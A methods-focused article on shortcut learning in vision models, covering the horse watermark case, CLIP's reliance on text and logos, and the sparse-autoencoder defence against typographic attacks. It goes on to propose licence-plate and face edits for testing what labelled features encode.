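Inspecting heat maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also automated the search. They shrank each heat map to 20 by 20 values, linked it to the most similar ones, and looked for clusters. The Fisher vector classifier's heat maps for horses fell into four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other show-jumping equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures.

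The same search exposed a fault in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. They had made images square by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane images this often added a plain blue band, which the network had learned to count as evidence for an aeroplane. They tried five other ways of making the images square, and each lowered the aeroplane score. Padding with random noise lowered it most, but part of that drop may be an artefact of the edit, because such noise is unlike anything in an ordinary photograph.

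### Removing the tag and pasting it onto a car

A heat map divides up the classifier's score but doesn't show what the score would have been without the tag, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the images. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse. The hot spot in the corner disappeared and the rest of the heat map stayed as it was. The deep network's output hardly changed.

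They then placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in this picture, but it detected one after they pasted in the tag. Removing the tag turned a positive horse score negative, and adding it did the reverse.

Removal and insertion tests rule out different explanations. Suppose the classifier follows one of four simple rules for answering "horse":

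| Rule | Horse without the tag | Car with the tag |
|---|---|---|
| The horse is enough, and the tag is irrelevant | horse | no horse |
| The tag is enough, and the horse is irrelevant | no horse | horse |
| Either one is enough | horse | horse |
| Both must be present | no horse | no horse |

The removal test gave "no horse", which fits the second and fourth rules. The insertion test gave "horse", which fits the second and third. Only the second rule fits both results.

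Together, the two tests also make it less likely that an editing artefact explains the results. A smear left by erasing the tag might lower the horse score, but it could not explain why pasting the tag elsewhere raises it. The deep network's steady output partly validates the edit, because it shows that the horse was still recognisable afterwards. But the Fisher vector classifier uses fine texture at a higher resolution, so it could respond to traces of editing that the deep network misses.

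The results on these edited pictures don't establish that the classifier always follows the second rule. Four fifths of the horse images have no tag, and the classifier could not have done as well if it had missed all of those. It adds up evidence from the whole image, so a clear view of a horse and rider can probably produce a positive score without the tag, while a less typical picture needs the tag to get one. The meadow may also have raised the score, since grass is a common background for horses. Pasting the tag onto a car in a city street would show whether the tag is enough without the grass. Pasting other text of the same size into the same corner would show whether the classifier responds to this tag or to small lettering in general.

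To gather evidence from more images, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared test pictures of horses with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the deep network.

They also showed how such a comparison can mislead. Both classifiers seemed to do better on pictures with a hurdle. But those pictures usually show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and the deep network's heat maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees but not the hurdle. Tagged and untagged pictures can also differ in ways other than the tag, so the few edited images remain the stronger evidence.

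### Why test accuracy hid the fault

From the horse scores alone, the Fisher vector classifier seemed to recognise horses about as well as the deep network did. Bach and colleagues report an average precision on horses of 80.45 percent for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60 percent for the deep network. Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the images that contain an object above those that don't. The gap was wider on sheep, where the figures were 49.58 and 74.04 percent, and over all 20 classes, where they averaged 59.99 and 72.12 percent.

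The test images could not reveal the problem because about a fifth of the horses in both the training and test images carried the tag. Suppose a classifier finds every tagged horse and 75 percent of the untagged ones. The share of test horses it finds is

$$0.2 \times 100\% + 0.8 \times 75\% = 80\%$$

The share drops to 75 percent on pictures from other sources, where none of the horse pictures has the tag. The test score also can't show that the classifier will mistake a tagged car for a horse if the test set has no tagged cars.

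Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that many of the untagged horse pictures come from show-jumping events, where hurdles are another easy cue. For boats, the classifier relied on water at the bottom of the picture, and when the researchers gave it a picture of a shipwreck on land, it labelled it "aeroplane".

Researchers call this kind of fault a Clever Hans effect, after an early twentieth-century horse that seemed to understand questions and do sums. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans took his answers from his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a human face. Asking him more questions would not have revealed this as long as the questioner stayed in view.

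The horse tag has since become a standard example. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) revisited it using heat maps that also show how certain each part of the explanation is, and these again highlighted the watermark, with high certainty. The classifiers that Bach and colleagues compared are now outdated, but the same kind of fault occurs in models that many current systems build on.

### Models trained without labels

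In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues tested whether a model that never saw the label "horse" could still rely on a tag that happens to accompany it. They studied CLIP and two models trained on images alone, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. These two learn to give similar internal descriptions to different crops and recolourings of the same picture.

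Without class labels there is no class score to explain, so Kauffmann and colleagues explained the similarity between two images, measured as the dot product of the vectors that the model produces for them. Their method, BiLRP, divides the similarity among pairs of patches, one from each image. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity came partly from a text logo in the lower left corner, while the similarity in SimCLR and Barlow Twins came from the trucks.

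They followed this up with an insertion test. On top of each model they trained a simple classifier to tell eight kinds of truck apart, then pasted a logo onto every test image, so that its presence no longer distinguished one kind from another. The preprint gives these accuracies in percent:

| Model | Original images | Logo on every image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| CLIP with text-responsive channels removed | 85.2 | 85.0 |
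| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 |

The three models other than CLIP lost at most 0.6 points, so the logo can't have covered much that matters for recognising trucks. The second row shows a feature ablation in which Kauffmann and colleagues removed the early-layer channels that responded most to text, and nearly all of CLIP's loss disappeared. Together, the insertion and ablation are good evidence that CLIP's errors come from its response to the logo. Early-layer channels may also respond to other small, sharp patterns, though, so inserting a patch of meaningless shapes would be a useful control.

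For 16 kinds of fish, they kept only test pictures that included people and rebalanced the classes. Accuracy fell from 83.1 to 75.6 percent for Barlow Twins, from 82.2 to 78.6 for SimCLR and from 86.5 to 83.8 for CLIP. This test is weaker than the logo test because pictures with people may be harder to classify, and the network trained with labels also lost 2.0 points.

The fault can also come from something no viewer would notice. Kauffmann and colleagues built a simple detector of manufacturing defects that measures how far a product photograph is from normal examples. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80 and the share of defects it missed rose from 4 to 26 percent, because it had relied on fine-grained noise that the better method removes. Blurring the input first raised the score to 0.93. A researcher who edits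 images should therefore save and resize the originals in the same way as the edited versions, or part of the measured effect may come from the processing.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these faults more to the training method than to the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and they argue that text, faces and other identifying features are especially useful for this. The explanation is plausible, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, because CLIP also learned from different images than SimCLR and Barlow Twins did.

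The fault can spread because developers build specialised models on top of general ones. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from the group's research institute, describes CLIP and similar models as a single point of failure. PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, also relies on text, in its case annotations on X-rays.

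Newer methods can find such faults without someone having to notice a bright corner in a heat map. *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025) presents one that needs little human annotation, and reports higher accuracy on the images that models had misclassified because of a shortcut.

### Text in the image and CLIP's features

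In the truck test, the logo misled CLIP without naming any of the classes. A more direct way to mislead it is to write the name of a wrong class on the image, which researchers call a typographic attack. CLIP classifies an image by comparing the image's vector with the vectors for sentences such as "A photo of a tabby cat" and picking the closest match. Writing "tiger" across a picture of something else can move the image's vector close enough to the vector for the tiger sentence that CLIP picks "tiger".

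Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, looked for the SAE features involved. They took ImageNet-100, a set of ordinary photographs in 100 classes, and made a second version of each image with text added. They then selected every feature $j$ in CLIP's last layer for which

$$\bar z_j(\text{with text}) > \bar z_j(\text{without text}) + \tau$$

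where $\bar z_j$ is the feature's average activation and $\tau$ was set to 1. Since every image has its own edited version, this amounts to an insertion test on the whole dictionary at once. They also added features whose directions were similar to those of the selected ones (a cosine similarity above 0.2). The final set had 495 of the 49,152 features, about 1 percent.

A feature that passes this test responds to the added text on average. A feature for sharp, high-contrast marks could also pass, and features added to the group because of their direction did not have to pass. So "text feature" is a reasonable label for the group but only a hypothesis for any one feature in it.

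Joseph and colleagues then switched off all 495 features and measured accuracy on three benchmarks of typographic attacks, the last of them by Materzyńska and colleagues. They compared the result with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that inserts a learned token before the class name in CLIP's text input. The figures are percentages:

| Benchmark | No defence | 495 features off | Defense-Prefix | Both |
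|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 66 | 72 | 73 | 73 |
| PAINT | 63 | 67 | 66 | 67 |
| Materzyńska | 54 | 79 | 83 | 88 |

Switching off the group of features helped on all three benchmarks, so CLIP's errors under attack depend on that group. On its own, Joseph and colleagues' defence beats Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by one point, although they describe it as state of the art. The two methods work best together on the Materzyńska benchmark.

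The ablation also lowered CLIP's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 points. This may be because some of the 495 features respond to things besides text, or because the writing in ordinary photographs sometimes helps CLIP find the right answer, as a logo on a garbage truck can.

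## Removing and replacing licence plates

A licence plate belongs on a car, unlike a copyright tag on a photograph of a horse, and nearly every car in a street photograph has a plate. A feature labelled "car" may respond to the whole vehicle, to any plate, to plates of one style or country, or to one particular number. A few edits to the same photograph can distinguish these four possibilities, which ordinary photographs rarely do.

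### The edits

The researcher first has to find every plate in the picture, including those on parked cars in the background, because one missed plate may keep the feature active. In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) describe a program that finds and hides plates in driving footage. It uses SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, to find the vehicles, then searches an enlarged crop of each vehicle for a plate. They counted a plate as hidden if the fill covered at least 80 percent of its bounding box. By that measure, the program hid 93.4 percent of the plates in their own recordings, compared with 81.5 percent without the enlarged crops.

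On PP4AV, a public collection of driving scenes, the program hid 7,436 of 7,787 plates, but it also filled 7,333 regions that matched no annotated plate. These false alarms do little harm when the aim is privacy, but in an experiment they change something other than the plate, so a person should check the masks before anyone measures an activation.

With the plate located, the researcher makes five edited versions:

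- Remove the plate by inpainting the area with plausible bumper.
- Inpaint an area of bumper of the same size and shape, and leave the plate alone. This is the control edit.
- Scramble the characters, keeping the font, the colours and the rest of the plate.
- Swap in a whole plate from another country.
- Show the original plate without a car, for example on a wall.

The removal mask should extend slightly beyond the plate, because a leftover frame or shadow still shows where the plate was. Buettner and colleagues widen each outline by a quarter of the plate's shorter side. Ideally, the bumper area used for the control edit should touch the same number of the model's patches as the plate does. Otherwise one edit may affect four patches and the other eight.

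Scrambling a plate by rearranging its characters keeps every letter in the picture, so the activation of a feature for the letter W would not change. It can also produce an impossible plate, because German numbers consist of a city code of up to three letters, one or two further letters and up to four digits. A random shuffle can therefore change the format as well as the number. Replacing the number with a new, valid one of the same length avoids both problems.

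For the plate without a car, real photographs are better than a plate pasted into an empty street. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) used real photographs in a similar way, collecting images for 100 object classes that show a misleading cue without the object itself, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. To find them, it ranked 9 million photographs by how strongly they activated an internal component of the classifier. That works for finding a classifier's mistakes, but in a plate test the researcher should choose photographs by their content, because photographs chosen for activating the feature will activate it whatever the feature's right label is.

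### What each result implies

The table gives the activation that each reading predicts. "Stays" means that it changes no more than under the control edit.

| Edit | Vehicle | Any plate | Style or country | One number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate removed | stays | falls | falls | falls |
| New characters, same style | stays | stays | stays | falls |
| Plate from another country | stays | stays | falls | falls |
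| Original plate, no car | low | high | high | high |

Each interpretation has a different column, so a clean set of results matches only one. Real features may not fit any column. If the activation falls when the plate is removed but is also low for a plate on a wall, the feature probably responds only to plates on vehicles. If removing the plate lowers the activation only halfway, the feature may add up evidence from the plate and the rest of the car.

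Two further edits test explanations that the table leaves out. Joseph and colleagues found a group of CLIP features that respond to added text, and licence plates contain text. Replacing the plate with a phone number in similar lettering would show whether the feature responds to plates or to writing in general. Replacing it with a blank plate would show whether a bright rectangle on a bumper is enough to activate the feature.

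Testing the "one number" reading requires swapping plates between two cars, because a number normally stays with its car. Suppose the feature fires on photographs of one grey saloon, and the researcher swaps that saloon's plate with another car's. If the feature now fires on the other car and not on the saloon, it responds to the number. If it still fires only on the saloon, it responds to something else about that vehicle, such as a dent or a windscreen sticker.

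### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A feature with the label "car" has these activations on one photograph:

| Version | Activation |
|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 |
| Plate removed | 1.0 |
| Equal area of bumper inpainted | 3.8 |
| Characters scrambled | 3.9 |

Removing the plate lowers the activation by 3.0, and inpainting the bumper lowers it by 0.2. The corrected effect is therefore

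$$\Delta_{\text{corr}} = 3.8 - 1.0 = 2.8, \qquad \frac{2.8}{4.0} = 70\%$$

of the original activation. Scrambling the characters lowers it by only 0.1, which is less than the effect of repainting a piece of bumper. So in this photograph the feature responds to the plate but not to its number, and "car" is a poor label for it.

"Licence plate" would be a better label, but the four measurements don't show whether the feature responds to plates in general or only to the original plate's style. A foreign plate would give an activation of about 3.9 in the first case and about 1.0 in the second. The activation of 1.0 that remains after the plate is removed may come from the vehicle, a trace of the plate that the edit missed, or a second plate in the background.

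Redrawing the original number with the same program is a closer control for scrambling than the bumper edit, because scrambling redraws the plate and leaves the bumper untouched. If the redrawn original also gave 3.9, the drop of 0.1 would come from the redrawing and not from the new characters.

### Several photographs of each vehicle

One photograph may be unusual, so a study needs many vehicles and several photographs of each, from different angles and in different light. For photograph $j$ of vehicle $v$, let $d_{vj}$ be the corrected effect. Photographs of the same car resemble each other, so the researcher first averages within each vehicle and then across the $n$ vehicles:

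$$\bar d_v = \frac{1}{m_v}\sum_{j=1}^{m_v} d_{vj}, \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v=1}^{n}\bar d_v, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $m_v$ is the number of photographs of vehicle $v$, $s$ is the standard deviation of the vehicle averages $\bar d_v$, and SE is the standard error of $\bar d$. In the invented example, 40 vehicles with five photographs each, a mean of 2.8 and $s = 1.2$ give a standard error of 0.19 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2.4 to 3.2. Treating all 200 photographs as independent, with the same spread, would make the interval less than half as wide, even though there are still only 40 vehicles.

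An average drop of 70 percent could come from the activation disappearing on 70 percent of the vehicles and staying the same on the others, perhaps because those have plates of another style. A plot with one point per vehicle would show this. When calculating the percentage, it is safer to divide the average effect by the average original activation than to average the percentages for individual photographs, since a photograph with an original activation near zero can produce a very large percentage.

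The top-activating photographs are extreme cases, so almost any change to them is likely to lower the activation. The control edit measures that drop, but the study should also include photographs with moderate activation, because a label should hold for those too.

Some comparisons need no editing. Buettner and colleagues mention that some US states do not require front plates, so photographs of the same car model with and without one already exist. A feature that encodes vehicles should also respond to side views, which usually show no plate. A weak response to them could mean that the feature encodes plates, but it could also mean that the feature responds more strongly to the fronts of cars.

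### Legibility at the model's input resolution

An unchanged response to scrambled characters is weak evidence about what a feature encodes if the model could not distinguish the characters. A standard European plate is 52 centimetres wide and 11 high, and a car is about 1.8 metres wide. If a car seen from the front fills the width of a 224-pixel image, its plate is about 65 pixels wide and 14 high. The plate is then shorter than one 16-pixel patch, and eight characters and a country band are each about seven pixels wide. In a street scene with several cars, each character spans far fewer pixels.

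In *License Plate Privacy in Collaborative Visual Analysis of Traffic Scenes*, Alvar, Uyanik and Bajić (2022) studied a model trained on images of 512 by 256 pixels. At that size the plates were too small for their plate-reading software, so they ran the plate experiments on images of 2048 by 1024 pixels.

A researcher should shrink each photograph to the model's input size before checking whether the plate is legible. Cropping closer to the car makes the characters larger but also removes some of the surrounding scene, so the original and all the edited versions need the same crop.

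If software can't read a plate, the model may still be able to tell it from another, because two plates may differ as patterns even if no single letter is clear. *Neural Signatures for Licence Plate Re-identification* (2017) presents matching plate images as an alternative to reading the characters when the same vehicles come past repeatedly. A more direct test than running plate-reading software is to change the characters and measure how much the model's vectors change. If no vector in a layer changes, no SAE feature computed from that layer can respond to the plate number.

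### Checking the edit with a plate reader

Plate-reading software is a good manipulation check because its score doesn't depend on the model under study. It has to run alongside a check on the rest of the picture. *Pre-capture Privacy via Adaptive Single-Pixel Imaging* (2024) uses both to compare a camera method that avoids recording plates with defocusing the image. The reading score counts a plate as correct only if every character is right, and the detection score measures how well a separate program finds ordinary objects.

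| Version | Plate reading | Object detection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.715 | 0.691 |
| Defocused | 0.0 | 0.254 |
| Selective method | 0.0 | 0.612 |

The two methods are equally good when judged only by the plate reader, but the detection score shows that defocusing also destroyed much of the evidence for everything else in the images. If a "car" feature stopped activating on the defocused images, the missing plate would be only one of many possible reasons.

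The original score of 0.715 means that the software failed on more than a quarter of the plates before any edit. Those plates should not count as successful removals. An all-or-nothing score can also drop to zero while most of the number is still legible. Alvar and colleagues use character recognition accuracy, which gives partial credit:

$$\mathrm{CRA} = \left(1 - \frac{\sum_k d(g_k, p_k)}{\text{total number of characters}}\right) \times 100$$

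For plate $k$, $g_k$ is the true number, $p_k$ is the number the software returned, and $d$ is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn $p_k$ into $g_k$. If editing the image leaves six of seven characters legible, the all-or-nothing score is 0 and the CRA is about 86.

A plate reader checks the number, but a detector is needed to check whether a plate is present. The detector should find no plate after removal. The reader should return the new number after scrambling and the original number after the control edit.

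### Blur, black boxes and inpainting

Each way of hiding a plate puts something new into the picture, and each leaves different parts of the plate behind.

Blurring a licence plate makes its characters illegible before it hides the plate. Alvar and colleagues blurred street scenes by increasing amounts and found that character recognition fell sharply. A blurred plate is still a pale rectangle in the middle of a bumper, so blurring tests whether the feature needs legible characters. If the feature stays active, it may still encode plates. A flat white fill, which Buettner and colleagues use for privacy, has the same weakness because it looks much like a blank plate.

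A black box removes the plate's colours and characters but adds a dark, sharp-edged rectangle with the plate's outline. If the model was trained on photographs with blacked-out plates, that rectangle may itself be a familiar cue for a car. Random noise is another possible fill. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) added noise to the regions that one internal feature highlighted, which lowered a classifier's accuracy by 46.2 points on pictures of woks and by 7.7 on desks. Part of each drop may come from the noise itself.

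Inpainting gives the most natural picture, but its failures can be harder to notice. A program may paint a new plate into the gap because it has learned that bumpers carry them. Some of the old content can also survive. When Buettner and colleagues tested an earlier inpainting method for faces, a face-matching program still linked 57.8 percent of the faces it had processed to the right original in one dataset and 75.5 percent in another.

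Replacing plates also introduces artefacts. *Fully Automated, Realistic License Plate Substitution in Real-Life Images*, by Kacmaz, Melchior and colleagues, describes a program for German plates. It converts the area around the plate into a cartoon-like image, draws a new number on it at the right angle, converts the result back into a realistic picture, and blends it into the photograph. The program also measures how well the outlines of the old and new plates overlap. About 68 percent of the training images had an overlap above 0.85, which usually meant a good fit. About 14 percent had an overlap below 0.75, and in these the new plate usually had the wrong perspective.

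To test how convincing the edits were, the researchers gave 48 people 1.5 seconds to judge each of 100 pictures, half of them edited. They included an edited picture only if its overlap was above 0.85. Participants accepted 44 percent of the edited pictures as real, compared with 76 percent of the untouched ones. The most accurate participants had looked for missing details on the plate, inspection stickers of the wrong colour and blurry edges. The researchers had resized all the pictures to one height because the inserted plates' lower resolution would otherwise have made them easy to spot.

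A vision model can also pick up such traces. Kacmaz and colleagues trained plate readers on 5,000 images and tested them on real photographs. Readers trained on real images got 33 percent of the plates entirely right, while those trained on generated images got 22 percent, so the generated plates differ from real ones in ways that affect a network. Redrawing the original number is therefore a useful control for a swap, because it adds the same soft edges and faulty stickers without changing the number.

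Rejecting poor fits biases the sample, because the rejected photographs tend to show plates at steep angles or in difficult light. The result then holds for cars seen fairly straight on. No single fill is safe for every model, so it is sensible to repeat the removal with two or three fills, each with its own control on the bumper. If the corrected effect is about the same with inpainting, blur and a black box, it is unlikely to be an artefact of the fill. If only blur leaves the activation high, the feature may respond to the plate's shape and position.

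### Editing at test time and retraining

Researchers can also study the role of plates by editing all the training images and training a new model. Retraining shows how well a model can do the task when plates were never available, whereas an edit at test time shows what an existing model relies on.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model finds the right vehicle in 95 percent of searches, but in only 60 percent when the plates are removed from the test images. A new model, trained and tested without plates, succeeds in 93 percent. The drop to 60 percent shows that the first model depended heavily either on plates or on images looking unedited, and a control edit would show which. The new model's 93 percent shows that other cues can almost replace the plates. Someone who ran only the retraining experiment might conclude that plates hardly matter and miss that the model in use may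 rely on them.

The difference is even greater for a labelled feature, because retraining produces new internal activity and a new SAE dictionary, which may have no counterpart to the old "car" feature. Including some edited images in training would make the edits less unlike the model's training data, but the results would then describe the new model rather than the original. Researchers have run retraining experiments mainly with faces.

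### Plate detail inside a traffic model

The design above is still a proposal. Searches of the preprint literature found no published test that removes a licence plate and measures the response of a single labelled feature. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the nearest case, a "car"-like SAE feature in DINOv2. Suppressing this feature removed every car and a van from the model's map of a street scene, but that doesn't show whether bodywork, wheels or plates activate it.

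Alvar and colleagues studied plate information in a larger group of features. Their model starts on a camera device, which computes 256 channels of features and sends them to a server. The server uses the channels to mark which pixels belong to roads, cars and other objects, to estimate depth, and to reconstruct the original picture. The researchers wanted to keep the server from reading plates without harming the first two tasks. They gave each channel $i$ a score:

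$$\mathcal{L}_i = |\Delta \mathrm{MSE}(T_i)| - \beta\,\big[I(T_i;Y_1) + I(T_i;Y_2)\big]$$

$\Delta\mathrm{MSE}(T_i)$ measures how much the reconstructed picture changes when channel $T_i$ is set to zero. The two $I$ terms measure the information the channel shares with the correct object map $Y_1$ and depth map $Y_2$. The weight $\beta$ was 10. A low score means the channel helps with objects and depth and adds little to the picture. The researchers compressed the 179 lowest-scoring channels lightly and the other 77 by varying amounts.

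When the 77 channels were lightly compressed, plate-reading software recovered nearly 70 percent of the characters from the reconstructed pictures. When those channels were compressed most heavily, it recovered none, while performance on objects and depth stayed roughly the same. Those channels therefore held most of the detail needed to read plates, and the other 179 were not enough by themselves.

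The result doesn't show that these channels are specific to plates, because Alvar and colleagues selected them for their effect on the whole picture, and heavier compression visibly degraded its detail. Shop signs and distant faces probably became harder to recognise too, and a test on street signs could have shown whether plates were affected differently. The experiment also doesn't quite show that the model can drop plate information from an image and still analyse that same image. The researchers measured object and depth performance on the small images, where their software couldn't read the plates anyway, and plate reading on the large ones.

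A single-feature test would need photographs with visible plates and reliable annotations. *Toward Unified Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification and Automatic License Plate Recognition* (2026) introduces a Brazilian collection, UFPR-VeSV, that may be suitable. Its creators blurred faces but not plates, which they say are not personal data in Brazil because they can't be linked directly to owners. They also labelled which photographs show the front or rear of a vehicle and which show no plate.

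### Vehicle re-identification

Plates matter most in vehicle re-identification, where a model searches pictures from many cameras for the vehicle in a query picture. The review *Trends in Vehicle Re-identification Past, Present, and Future* (2021) describes reading the plate as the conventional way to identify a vehicle. This often fails because the camera's resolution is too low, characters such as 8 and B are easy to confuse, or the plate is hidden, missing or fake (Xu, Yan and Tian, 2017, *Learning a Repression Network for Precise Vehicle Search*). Re-identification models are therefore meant to recognise a vehicle by its appearance.

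Many datasets hide licence plates for privacy, which also stops models from using the numbers. *VERI-Wild*, with 416,314 images of 40,671 vehicles, masks them. In *CityFlow* (2019), an automatic detector redacted plates and faces in the videos, and people then refined the redactions by hand. *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset for detecting vehicles in the traffic of developing cities, blurs plates only after annotators have labelled the sharp images, so models train on blurred ones.

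If a training set masks or blurs licence plates, it contains few or no sharp ones, so a "car" feature in a model trained on it may respond to the mask or blur. For these models, the removal test should inpaint the masked area.

Models can still find individual vehicles when the licence plates are hidden. In *Mixture of Enhanced-View Experts for Multi-Query Vehicle ReID and A Large-Scale Benchmark*, Zheng, Zhen and colleagues (2026) masked the plates in LCRI-1K, a collection of 107,805 images of 1,090 vehicles from 23,637 cameras. Given three pictures of a vehicle, their model ranked a correct match first in 92.3 percent of searches. Measuring how much visible plates would have helped would require testing on the same photographs with the plates left in.

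Xu and colleagues looked for the cues that such models use instead. They slid a small black square across each picture and recorded how much the model's internal description changed at each position. The part of their model trained to tell similar vehicles apart reacted most when the square covered the top left of the windscreen, where owners in the city they studied must put inspection stickers, whose order and pattern vary from car to car. The parts trained to recognise model and colour reacted mainly when it covered the front of the vehicle. Because the square is always the same size, the other positions serve as a control for any one position, but only a rough one, since a black square changes a white bonnet far more than a dark windscreen.

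How well models pick up such details depends on the vehicles they were trained on. Ben Mabrouk, Tadros and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization Limits in Vehicle Re-Identification* that at least 90 percent of the test vehicles in *VERI-Wild* and VeRi-776, another widely used collection, have look-alikes of the same type, colour and model in the training set. They retrained three models on types such as saloons and SUVs, then tested them on those types and on unfamiliar ones such as buses and pick-ups. On *VERI-Wild*, the best model's mean average precision fell from 99.1 percent on familiar types to 70.0 percent on unfamiliar ones. When the query and candidate images showed the same side of the vehicle, so that stickers, scratches and logos could help, it fell from 99.2 to 84.2 percent. A feature that seems to single out one car may be responding to its type and colour, so the test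 should include look-alikes with different plates and stickers.

Masking can also be incomplete. In *A privacy-compliant approach to responsible dataset utilisation for vehicle re-identification*, Qian, Barthélemy and colleagues (2024) report that some plates in VeRi-776 are still visible. They also found that some images in VehicleID, the collection of 221,763 images that Xu and colleagues used, show the faces of drivers and passengers, including children. Others have the time and details of the trip written across them in red.

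If the same person drives a car past several cameras, a model could match the driver's face instead of the car. Qian and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test whether any model does this. The red writing could also mislead a model, for instance if its position or format differs between cameras.

Qian and colleagues tried to clean the pictures with CycleGAN, a program that learns to convert images from one collection into the style of another. Converting VehicleID pictures into the style of VeRi-776 blurred or erased the faces and removed all or part of the writing. It also turned some red cars into taxis, painted bushes over bumpers in night pictures and added licence plates that had not been there. Qian and colleagues attribute the added plates to the unmasked plates in VeRi-776. If a re-identification model responds differently to a converted picture, the cause could therefore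 be a new plate as easily as a missing face. To test whether the driver affects the model's response, an editor would have to change only the face behind the windscreen, repaint an equal area of glass as the control, and run a plate detector on both versions.

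## Hiding faces in person recognition and image classification

Person re-identification is the same task as vehicle re-identification, but with pedestrians, and the face seems the most obvious cue. Faces are also personal data, which has given researchers a practical reason to hide them and measure the effect. As a result, there is much more evidence about faces than about licence plates, but nearly all of it concerns a model's accuracy rather than the activation of a labelled feature.

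### Blurred faces in five pedestrian datasets

Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues (2020), in *How important are faces for person re-identification?*, blurred the faces in five public datasets and tested six models. They compared three conditions: sharp images throughout, sharp training images with blurred test images, and blurred images for both. Averaged over the six models, the mean average precision in percent was:

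| Dataset | Sharp throughout | Only test images blurred | Training and test images blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market1501 | 70.6 | 69.7 | 70.4 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | 62.0 | 60.0 | 61.2 |
| Airport | 51.1 | 49.4 | 50.3 |
| CUHK03 | 44.7 | 44.4 | 44.2 |
| VIPeR | 36.3 | 34.6 | 35.5 |

The reported average drop over all 30 combinations of model and dataset was 1.39 points when only the test images were blurred and 0.63 points after retraining. One result looks odd because a model called BoT improved on CUHK03, from 58.4 to 67.9 percent, when the test faces were blurred, and the paper does not explain why. Without that result, the average drop before retraining is about 1.7 points, which is still small.

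The images partly explain why the drop is so small. VIPeR images are 48 pixels wide and 128 high, and a typical face box measures about 20 by 19 pixels, or 6 percent of the image. Many pedestrians also have their backs to the camera. Even at a very permissive setting, the face detector found a face in only 42 percent of the images from one VIPeR camera and 8 percent from the other. In three of the other datasets it missed about a tenth of the faces, so those stayed sharp. The average therefore includes many searches in which no face was visible or the face was left unedited.

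There was no control edit, such as blurring an equal area of the jacket, so some of the drop may be due to the blur itself. Dietlmeier and colleagues did compare five ways of hiding faces. BoT's score on Market1501 fell from 94.1 percent to 93.4 with black boxes and 94.0 with coarse pixels, and the other three methods were in between. For this model, then, the small drop doesn't depend on facial detail that survived the blur.

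### What retraining can recover

When accuracy recovers after training on blurred images, the model may have learned to rely more on other cues, become used to the blur, or learned to recognise people from their blurred faces. The third is possible, since *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) describes networks trained on blurred faces that picked the right person out of 40 more than half the time, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing.

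The black-box results make the third explanation unlikely for BoT on Market1501. After retraining with black boxes, BoT scored 93.8 percent, almost as high as with sharp faces, and a black box contains no facial detail to learn from. But this is only one model on one dataset, and hiding the faces had initially lowered its score by less than a point.

Retraining works much less well when the task is to find the face. Klomp, van Rijn and colleagues, in *Safe Fakes*, trained face detectors on edited images and tested them on unedited ones. Detectors trained on blurred faces learned to find blurred boxes and did considerably worse on real faces. Replacing the training faces with ones generated by the program DeepPrivacy lowered mean average precision only from 91.0 to 88.3 percent. As with masked licence plates, a "face" feature in a detector trained on blurred images may respond to the blur.

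### Faces in ImageNet

ImageNet is a standard collection for object classification. Only three of its 1,000 classes are kinds of people, but people appear in the background of many other pictures. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) located the faces with a commercial detector and had crowdworkers correct the results. The corrected results included 562,626 faces, in 17 percent of the images.

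They then trained 15 network designs, three times each, on the original images, on images with blurred faces, and on images with a grey patch over each face. They tested each network on images edited in the same way as its training images. The average accuracies in percent were:

| Faces | Correct class ranked first | Correct class in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0 | 89.1 |
| Blurred | 69.4 | 88.6 |
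| Covered | 69.1 | 88.4 |

Blurring faces lowered overall accuracy by 0.6 points, but this figure understates the effect on images with faces, which make up 17 percent of the total. If the whole loss fell on those images, accuracy on them dropped by about 3.5 points (0.6/0.17).

The loss was largest for objects that people hold or wear close to the face:

| Class | Share of the object covered by faces | Drop in top-five accuracy |
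|---|---|---|
| Harmonica | 29.1% | 8.9 points |
| Mask | 24.8% | 8.7 points |
| Snorkel | 30.5% | 6.0 points |

These drops don't show that the networks used faces as a cue for harmonicas, because players hold the instrument against the mouth, so blurring the face blurs the harmonica too. Testing whether they did would require pictures in which the harmonica is well away from the face.

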